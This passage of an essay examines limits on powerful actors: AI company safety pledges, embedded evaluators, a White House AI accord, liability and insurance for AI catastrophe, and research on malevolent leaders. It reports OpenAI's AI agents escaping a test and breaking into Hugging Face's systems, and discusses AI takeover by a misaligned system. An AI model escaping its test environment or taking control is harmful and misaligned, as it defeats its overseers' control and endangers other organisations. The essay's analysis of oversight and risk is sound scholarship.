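Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, instead wrote limits for itself. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. No outsider had a right to enforce the pledge, and the company's board could amend the policy.

It did so in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that, in the racing models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn, a careful developer that holds back alone may let a reckless one win without making anybody safer. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe this, and they may be right.

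Still, the change weakened the pledge where it would have mattered most. What remains of it applies mainly to a company with a long lead, which loses little by pausing. When rivals are close, a company loses more by pausing and is most tempted to cut corners. Promises of this kind have some value, because a company that drops one has to do so publicly and explain why, but they don't bind people who have changed their minds.

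### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal without waiting for the others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

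Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members with nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication.

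Gyges (2026) had already argued, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also doubted METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The comparison with banks does seem to fail on authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But Gyges's verdict is too sweeping if METR can publish what it finds. METR can't stop a training run, but it can warn regulators, customers and staff that one is dangerous, and people would notice if Anthropic ended its access shortly afterwards.

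Another problem is that Anthropic directly pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, while a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By Hume's test, Accenture's interest is much closer to Anthropic's than to the public's.

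OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team and OpenAI hasn't approved that employee in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work,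 that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is valuable because the public can learn that OpenAI obstructed the evaluation, even if it never learns what OpenAI refused to confirm.

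Employees may still hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

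Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", though he thought the company had not kept Altman's promise. Leaders chose to accept these limits, perhaps under public pressure, and they can largely choose how far the limits go. This is a difficulty for the view that limits matter more than intent, because the limits depend partly on the good will that Hume thought was no security.

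### The accord and the attorney general

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. No court can enforce it. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

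The companies agreed to some deadlines under the accord when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They committed less firmly to board oversight, saying they "will aim" to have a committee of each board review compliance by the same date. The deadlines make a failure easier to see, but the government has announced no penalty for missing them.

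A voluntary standard can also displace a stricter promise. OpenAI presented its assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access, and he hoped the pilot would be a step towards it.

California used a law that the companies can't rewrite. On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company because OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and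 he brought them four months after the break-in, so even a complete victory would be the kind of correction Popper had in mind rather than a refusal beforehand.

California has a financial interest too, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient with OpenAI and Anthropic, though Bonta still sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to the two companies, and that this money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus.

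## How malice and recklessness compare in expected harm

The penalties California is seeking from OpenAI might make a careless company more careful, but they would do much less to deter someone who wanted to cause the damage. Anyone deciding which limits to put in place therefore needs to know whether most of the danger comes from malice or recklessness. People often confuse two different comparisons when they answer that question.

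Whether a malicious person would do more harm than a reckless one with the same power is a separate question from which group accounts for more of the total harm people face. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a murderer is a more dangerous neighbour than a careless driver, but in many countries road accidents kill more people than murderers do.

### A hundred candidates

Suppose 100 people are candidates for a post with the power to cause a catastrophe. All the figures are invented. One candidate is malicious and would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in office. Sixty are reckless and would each have a 5 per cent chance. The other 39 are so careful that their risk is negligible.

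The malicious candidate is ten times as likely as any of the reckless ones to cause a catastrophe if he gets the post. But if every candidate is equally likely to get it, the chance that he gets it and causes a catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The chance that one of the reckless candidates does so is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, which is six times as high.

Now suppose the malicious candidate is ten times as likely to get the post as anyone else, perhaps because he lies well and wants it more. His chance rises to 10 in 109. He now contributes about 0.046 to the total danger, more than the reckless candidates' contribution of about 0.028, and the total has roughly doubled.

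The order can also reverse without any such advantage. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and so far every catastrophe has counted as equally bad. If a malicious catastrophe is more than six times as bad as a reckless one, malice accounts for more expected harm even when everyone has the same chance of the post. The two factors multiply. Let *k* be how many times likelier the malicious candidate is to gain power, and *s* how many times worse his catastrophes are. Malice accounts for more of the expected harm when

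*k* × *s* > (60 × 0.05)/(1 × 0.5) = 6.

So it would be enough if he were three times as likely to win and his catastrophes were slightly more than twice as bad. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be far worse than extinction might put *s* in the hundreds, and would then hardly need to think about *k*.

But the threshold of six depends on the invented figures. The threshold would be 24 if the reckless candidates each ran a 20 per cent risk, and 1.2 if they each ran a 1 per cent risk. Boldness may also help reckless people win power. If it made each of them twice as likely to win as a careful candidate, the malicious candidate would need to be twelve times as likely to win as a careful one for the expected harms to be equal. Settling the comparison therefore requires evidence on whether malevolent people really do reach power more often.

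Totals are also an imperfect guide to where effort does most good. If all candidates are equally likely to win, persuading all sixty reckless ones to cut their risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would reduce the danger by 0.006, slightly more than excluding the malicious candidate would. If the malicious candidate is ten times as likely to win as each of the others, excluding him reduces the danger by about 0.043, nearly eight times as much as the same cut in the reckless candidates' risk.

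### Small risks that accumulate

Powerful people often keep their power for decades and gamble more than once. A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year becomes a risk of about 39.5 per cent over 50 years, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. If Carla keeps taking her 5 per cent gamble, the total risk passes the malicious candidate's 50 per cent on the fourteenth release. By then she may have had thirteen good harvests, which most people would take as proof of her judgement.

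This calculation assumes that she never learns. If she investigated every near miss and halved the risk each year, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent however long she continued. The danger a reckless person poses over a lifetime therefore depends heavily on how she responds to near misses.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, convert in the other direction, from risk per century to risk per decade. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent of one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, equivalent to a constant 1.85 per cent a decade. They calculate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance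 of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Ord's figures don't separate malice from recklessness. An engineered pandemic could start with a terrorist or with a leak from a respectable laboratory. But AI has the largest of the three estimates, and in Shulman and Thornley's account of that risk, nobody wants the disaster. Competing developers hurry, and one of them trains a powerful system that pursues a goal they never intended. On these estimates, unintended harm would be a large part of the total, although Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative of the three.

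### Error and terror

Writers on existential risk often call unintended catastrophes "error" and intended ones "terror", a distinction that IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. Error is broader than recklessness because it also includes negligence and unavoidable mistakes.

Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that surprisingly few people would want to cause human extinction, because they would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die themselves. That excludes most states and political terrorists, who hope to rule the world or change it, and even many apocalyptic groups. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its own members to survive Armageddon. Torres found no major sect that had wanted to destroy the whole world and itself, though a few lone killers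 might have done so if they could. By contrast, a great many people could cause a catastrophe by accident.

If the catastrophe is extinction, 50 per cent is probably too high for an ordinary tyrant, who needs people to rule. The figure may be more realistic if the catastrophe is a permanent dictatorship, which Torres also counts as existential and which doesn't require anyone to be suicidal.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines five hundred people who each have a button that would destroy civilisation and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. The chance that at least one of them presses theirs within a decade is about 99 per cent. Torres concludes that error could be an even greater threat than terror if dangerous technology becomes widely available.

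Nobody in the example is malicious, however, so it can't show whether malice or error is the larger threat. Suppose one person in a thousand would press the button deliberately at the first opportunity. The chance that the 500 include at least one such person is about 39 per cent. Error is then the bigger danger, but only because the example assumes a high accident rate of 1 per cent per person per decade. If that rate were 0.01 per cent, the chance of an accident among the 500 would be about 5 per cent, and malice would be by far the bigger danger.

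The same article compares a peaceful world, where nearly everyone has access to a doomsday weapon, with a world of psychopaths, where a quarter of the people share a single one. Torres considers the psychopaths' world riskier. That is plausible if only deliberate use matters, but at the accident rate in the button example, the peaceful world would almost certainly destroy itself within a decade. Torres later acknowledges part of this problem, noting that moral character seems to have no connection with avoiding errors.

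Some agents are both malicious and reckless. A doomsday cult might accidentally release a pathogen while preparing for an attack. A state might launch enough missiles to defeat its rivals, misjudge the effects of the smoke, and cause a nuclear winter that nobody wanted. Such agents intend one harm and recklessly risk a much larger one, so attributing every catastrophe they cause to malice would understate the danger from recklessness.

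The people most responsible for a catastrophe may not be malicious. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophes, calls those who would be most responsible "Agents of Doom". Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, recommends combining Kemp's approach with the study of people who would want a catastrophe.

### What the averages leave out

People react to the precautions that others take against them, so a fixed probability such as 5 or 50 per cent doesn't fully describe the risk a person poses.

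Suppose a pathogen could escape from a laboratory in ten ways, and a safety team closes off nine of them. If accidents are equally likely at each, the team has prevented 90 per cent of them. But a saboteur who knows the building will use the tenth. He will also hide his intentions, so his assurances can't be relied on, and, like Anna, he will try again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten will succeed is about 65 per cent. Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents, failed because it lacked the technology and expertise, and killed at least 12 people with sarin instead.

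Carla does not want to evade a precaution that protects the crops. If a trial shows that the microbe is spreading, she may stop. If she lives in the region, she shares the danger. She also compares costs with benefits, so a fine or a higher insurance premium could change her mind.

Some reckless people are more dangerous than that description suggests. Suppose Carla is certain the risk is 0.1 per cent, although her biologists put it at 5 per cent. She blames a bad trial on whoever ran it and takes a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. Sharing the danger doesn't restrain her, because she doesn't believe in it and would plant the microbe in her own garden. Someone who accepted the biologists' figure would see a $10 billion penalty after a disaster as an expected cost of $500 million, but Carla would see it as $10 million.

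She may also start to behave in ways that people associate with malice. She might hide the trial results in the sincere belief that timid officials would misread them, and she might search the regulations for a loophole as energetically as any saboteur searches a building. She would still be horrified if the crops failed and would help to clean up afterwards, which Anna would not. Until then, an outsider could have trouble telling them apart. (The generalisation about malice has exceptions too, since a cruel man who values his own life may respond very well to threats.)

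### Precautions that suit each

The safest way to deal with someone who searches for gaps in safeguards and keeps trying is to keep the means of harm away from him. That requires screening candidates before appointing them, excluding people who show clear signs of malice, and using security to stop outsiders from stealing what they couldn't get by appointment. It also makes sense to limit what any one person can do alone.

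A rule that two people must agree before anyone acts protects much better against a rare fault than a common one. If one person in a hundred is malicious, the chance that two people chosen independently are both malicious is one in ten thousand, so the rule is excellent protection provided a malicious person can't deceive the other signatory. If sixty in a hundred are reckless, the chance that both are reckless is 36 per cent, so the rule is poor protection, and it matters much more who the second person is. Carla's deputy probably shares her optimism. The farmers whose crops are at stake have a good reason to look for flaws in the plan, and if she needed their consent, she would have to show them the trials or offer them compensation.

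Independent risk estimates help for the same reason, as long as Carla can't overrule them. If six outside biologists put the risk at 5 per cent, a careful person will revise her view, but an overconfident one won't. The estimate therefore has to affect what she is allowed to do or how much she must pay, whether or not she believes it.

Insurance can have this effect because the insurer sets the price, but it suits accidents better than attacks. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that criminals react to insurance. Kidnappers may prefer insured victims because they expect a larger ransom, and a company that improves its security may only divert attackers to a neighbour. Terrorists and hackers also change their tactics, which makes past losses a poor guide to future ones. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund this research.

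### Liability when nobody could pay

Most recent work on using liability against recklessness in AI is about developers that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Liability gives a developer a financial reason to be careful, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much larger it might be. This matters a great deal if most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, as Weil says in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

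Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than $5 billion on preventing the disaster.

Weil proposes charging for the missing $45 billion earlier. When a company causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, through the same kind of failure that might have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the company has a 90 per cent chance of causing such a near miss first, damages of $50 billion would make up the difference. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the damages would have to be $450 billion, which the company doesn't have. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails for catastrophes that are unlikely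 to come with any warning.

He also accepts, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the warnings without making a catastrophe much less likely. He answers that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the risk of catastrophe, so that a company would pay most for harms whose prevention would also reduce that risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that judges and juries could estimate that connection consistently. Trout also objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional, that suitable near misses might be hard to find, and that the signal to developers would be so indirect that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

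Trout proposes that developers pay the government a compulsory fee for each large training run, before anything goes wrong, and that the government act as insurer of last resort. The fee would depend on estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers might still collude to keep everyone's fees low, so Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

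A fee's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the developer believes. The overconfident founder who expects a $10 billion penalty to cost her almost nothing would still have to pay the full fee. Because she pays it in advance, nobody has to survive the catastrophe to collect it. But the fee can be no more accurate than the survey used to set it, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

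### What insurers can add

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 2 per cent of the trillion-dollar disaster in the example. He still expects insurance to make smaller catastrophes less likely, and precautions against those should often help against larger ones.

The evidence on whether insurance makes firms safer is mixed. In the studies that Trout collects, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, because somebody else was paying. Cover for rare, costly accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made them safer. Insurers with a lot to lose do more to reduce risk. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for the riskier ones. Insurers price known dangers reasonably well, but the attacks of 11 September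 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them by surprise.

Founders who underestimate a risk will also buy too little insurance against it. Trout therefore thinks governments would have to make insurance compulsory, ideally through a specialised insurer that the major developers own together. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory insurance to auditors that developers choose, because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the danger. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, would go beyond ordinary insurance with catastrophe bonds, whose investors collect interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

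The nuclear industry is a precedent for combining private and public insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how American insurers shared the first layers of the risk and the federal government guaranteed damages beyond them. It also warns that people may disagree about what counts as an insurable "AI incident". The government's nuclear fees had the flaw that they didn't discourage recklessness. According to Trout, the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so operators saved nothing by running the plant more carefully.

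### Whether money changes their minds

All these proposals assume that the people running AI companies care about cost. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for a huge market and the founders' optimism matter more than the prospect of bankruptcy. An altruist who would accept bankruptcy to help billions of people may be even harder to influence.

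Compulsory insurance could restrain even her, though, because she couldn't legally go ahead without it. If no insurer would accept the risk at a price she could afford, their refusal would work as a veto, whatever her motives. Insurers would in effect be giving or withholding consent on behalf of the people at risk. This safeguard would be weak if the government covered whatever insurers refused, at a fee too low to discourage anyone.

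Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use it mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers gain from taking risks with other people's safety. By 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), his proposal combined liability without proof of fault, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability without fault could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. Trout (2024) takes a middle position in *Liability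 and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, in which insurers help identify the risks and regulators then write better rules.

Liability is weakest against governments. Many are immune from lawsuits, and Weil points out that officials respond much more to political pressure than to damages that taxpayers would pay. If a government took over the leading AI laboratories, a reckless minister could put far more at risk than any company could, and neither a court nor an insurer would be likely to stop him.

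## Whether good intent can be recognised and whether it lasts

If neither a court nor an insurer could stop a reckless or cruel minister, everyone else would depend on keeping such people out of office. That is hard if malevolent people are unusually good at winning power, if decent people change once they have it, or if nobody can tell the two kinds of people apart beforehand.

### Who becomes a leader

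Psychologists who study malevolent traits in leaders distinguish *emergence* from *effectiveness*. Emergence is whether others come to see someone as a leader or give them a leading post, and effectiveness is how well that person then does the job.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples on psychopathy. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective as leaders. They did worse at inspiring and developing their followers. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective, while women with them were no more likely to become leaders and were rated less effective. Credé told Medical Xpress, in *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), that there was no evidence for the popular idea that psychopaths fill executive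 suites.

The link with leader emergence also depends on how researchers measure it. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that psychopathy correlated with the number of leadership posts people had held, but not with how their peers rated them as informal leaders. Perhaps people high in psychopathy impress those who appoint leaders more than they impress their peers.

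*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader, across 18 samples and 3,131 people, but only 0.03 between narcissism and being an effective one. Narcissists tend to be outgoing, and they were no more likely to emerge as leaders than equally outgoing people who weren't narcissists. Familiarity seemed to weaken their appeal. The correlation with emergence was 0.18 when the raters had known someone for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, though the margins of error overlap. In an earlier study by Delroy Paulhus, groups met for discussions over several weeks. Members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, and as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

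A newer analysis by Marbut, Harms and Credé covers Machiavellianism in 163 samples and more than half a million people. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the analysis found no consistent link between the trait and gaining a leading post or being seen as effective. But people who worked under Machiavellian leaders had much worse experiences, and the trait explained more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. Narcissism shows a similar contrast, and *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) puts its correlation with destructive leadership at 0.44. So these traits seem to predict how leaders treat their subordinates much better than they predict who becomes a leader.

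A weak correlation can still matter when very few people gain power. Suppose that narcissism and success in gaining power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.16. If the most successful 1 per cent of people gain power, about 5 per cent of them will come from the most narcissistic 2 per cent of the population. If only one person in a million gains power, the figure is about 10 per cent. Extreme narcissists would be about two and a half times as likely as other people to gain power in the first case, and about five and a half times as likely in the second. In the invented contest among a hundred candidates, if the catastrophes were equally bad, a malicious candidate needed a sixfold advantage before malice accounted for more expected harm than recklessness. An advantage of the size estimated here would fall short of that, though only slightly in the one-in-a-million case.

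That calculation extrapolates well beyond the evidence. Two-thirds of the samples on emergence consisted of undergraduates, and none involved choosing a head of state. Using the correlation of 0.09 for people who know each other better lowers the 5 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Narcissism also differs from malice, and the results for psychopathy and Machiavellianism are weaker. The studies suggest that malevolent people are unlikely to have a large general advantage, but they can't rule one out for the few posts that matter most.

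### What a seizure of power reveals

In most of these studies other people chose the leaders, but *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which Davidson describes as a rough note, considers a person who uses AI to take control of the world. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and many would refuse total power, so whoever seizes it would not be a random member of the population. Davidson expects that person to be self-obsessed and to have strongly malevolent traits. He applies the same reasoning to AI, since an AI that took over would be one whose training had failed in at least one important way. He still leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, partly because people can be sadistic or vengeful.

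How far a seizure of power should lower our opinion of someone depends on how much readier cruel people are to do it. Suppose that 10 per cent of the people who get the chance are cruel, that half of the cruel ones would take it, and that 5 per cent of the others would. The probability that a person who has seized power is cruel is then

(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

If 40 per cent of the others would also take the chance, the probability is only about 0.12, hardly more than before.

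Forty per cent might not be absurd. Davidson concedes that seizing power mostly shows that someone doesn't feel bound by the law or by other people's freedom, and shows less about what they want to do afterwards. A kind person who judges actions only by their results, such as Carla, could talk herself into seizing power because she could do so much good with it. A related reply is that taking over with AI could require less appetite for dominating people and more technical foresight than an ordinary coup. If so, the people who managed it might be no worse than average.

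Davidson also suggests that many malevolent people behave badly because it gets them something, so a ruler who already has everything might behave better. Readers disputed this in the LessWrong discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. One pointed out that past conquerors were decent to some people because they needed their cooperation, and an obedient AI would remove that need. Another thought that even a bad ruler would keep people alive, because almost everyone wants something from others, whether love or fear. The first reader replied that a dictator might find AI companions just as satisfying. Survival would also be little comfort to people whose ruler wants them to be afraid.

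Davidson is surely right about which way a seizure of power should move our estimate. We can only guess how far it should move, because nobody has ever seized that much power. The argument also applies much less to someone who wins an election or whose company happens to invent a powerful technology first.

### What power does to people

A leader might also be decent while rising to power and change afterwards. To tell whether power changes people or whether those who gain it were already different, researchers have to give power to people at random, or compare people who only just gained it with people who only just missed it.

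In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) surveyed 173 working adults to study moral identity, meaning how central traits such as fairness and compassion are to a person's sense of self. Among people with a weak moral identity, those who felt more powerful reported more selfish conduct at work. This pattern did not appear among people with a strong moral identity.

DeCelles and colleagues then ran an experiment with 102 undergraduates. Some wrote about a time when they had held power, and the others wrote about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win anything. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak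 moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Power seemed to make people act more in line with their moral identity, whether it was weak or strong.

This pattern would be encouraging if it held for rulers, but the experiment had only about fifty students in each group, which is few for detecting it. Remembering power is also much milder than having it.

Some better-known experiments on induced power have failed to replicate. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) asked 42 people to hold expansive or cramped postures for two minutes. They reported that the expansive postures raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people more willing to gamble. In the expansive group, 86 per cent took a small bet, compared with 60 per cent in the other group. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people. Participants who held expansive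 postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and willingness to gamble did not change. Carney later said she no longer believed the effects were real.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 has fared little better. Philip Zimbardo assigned students to play guards or prisoners, and stopped the experiment after six days because some of the guards had become abusive. Le Texier searched the archives and found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners (*Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, 2019). Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study of 15 men with the BBC, but gave the guards no such instructions. The guards were uneasy about using their authority and the prisoners overthrew them, although some participants later proposed a harsher regime.

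*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which leaders decided what they and their followers would actually be paid. Leaders could choose options that enriched themselves while shrinking the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, they did this more when they had more followers and more freedom of choice. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

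This result is more worrying than that of DeCelles and colleagues. It is probably also better evidence, because the leaders' decisions cost other people money. Both studies found that character matters at first, but their results differ on whether it continues to matter. A laboratory game also lasts only about an hour, far less than the thirty years a ruler may have in power.

Evidence from outside the laboratory has a different weakness, which is that it can't easily separate a change in people's intentions from a change in their opportunities. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, compared the wealth that Indian parliamentary candidates had to disclose. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster than those of the runners-up, even in very close elections, where winners and runners-up should have been similar people. Office clearly made a difference,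 but it may have given the winners opportunities that the losers would have taken just as eagerly.

Some writers on AI predict instead that absolute power might make a mildly good person better. They argue that people become worse while competing for power, because rivals exploit trust and ruthless people tend to win, whereas someone whose power was completely secure could safely be kind. No ruler's career can refute this theory, because no ruler has been completely secure. Robespierre argued against the death penalty in 1791 and helped to lead the Terror two years later, but he had enemies everywhere. A better objection is that nobody dares to contradict a secure ruler, and most people learn that they have been cruel or mistaken because somebody tells them.

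### What a promise to do good proves

Almost everyone who seeks great power says they want to benefit other people, some because they mean it and others because it is useful to say. We can use Bayes' rule to measure how much we learn from hearing it. We multiply the odds that someone is sincere by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sincere person would make the statement divided by the probability that an insincere person would.

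Suppose that 80 per cent of the candidates for a post are sincere, and that 99 per cent of sincere candidates and 95 per cent of insincere ones promise to serve humanity. A promise then raises the probability that a candidate is sincere from 80 per cent to about 80.7 per cent. If insincere candidates are more likely to promise, say 99 per cent of them against 90 per cent of sincere ones, a promise lowers that probability to about 78 per cent.

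Voters can learn very little from a candidate's promise to care about them, but much more from silence. In the first case only 1 per cent of sincere candidates and 5 per cent of insincere ones make no promise, so a silent candidate has about a 44 per cent chance of being sincere.

Honesty is also a poor guide, because people deceive themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that we come to believe flattering things about ourselves because this makes us more persuasive. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this idea in two experiments with 688 people. After everyone took a difficult test, half learned that they could earn money by convincing strangers they had done well. This half became more overconfident in private, before meeting anyone, and the researchers found that greater confidence made people more persuasive.

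The same could easily happen to someone who needs investors, voters or staff to believe that she will use power well. She would pass a lie detector test, and her friends could truthfully say that she is sincere.

### Better evidence than promises

Questionnaires reveal intent better than speeches do when little depends on the answers. According to Dolan, Machiavellian people readily admitted to researchers that they reject conventional ethics, though they would presumably be less frank when applying for a job. Narcissists may answer honestly and still mislead, because they overrate themselves. In the analysis by Grijalva and colleagues, narcissism had a correlation of 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own effectiveness, but only 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings of it.

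*80,000 Hours' Risks from malevolent actors* describes a proposal by Althaus and Baumann to develop better tests for malevolent traits, which might allow societies to make "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office. Because malevolent people are rare, even a good test could flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is dangerously malevolent, and that the test correctly classifies 90 per cent of malevolent candidates and 90 per cent of the others. Eleven of every twelve people it flags will be innocent. A positive result might justify investigating a candidate further, but it would hardly justify barring them from office.

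People who have worked under a leader often know things about them that nobody else does. Marbut told Dolan that peers and supervisors tend not to realise how vicious the worst Machiavellian leaders are. He recommended interviewing those leaders' subordinates, provided their anonymity is absolutely guaranteed. Landay also advised employers to talk to a candidate's subordinates, peers and supervisors instead of relying on quarterly figures.

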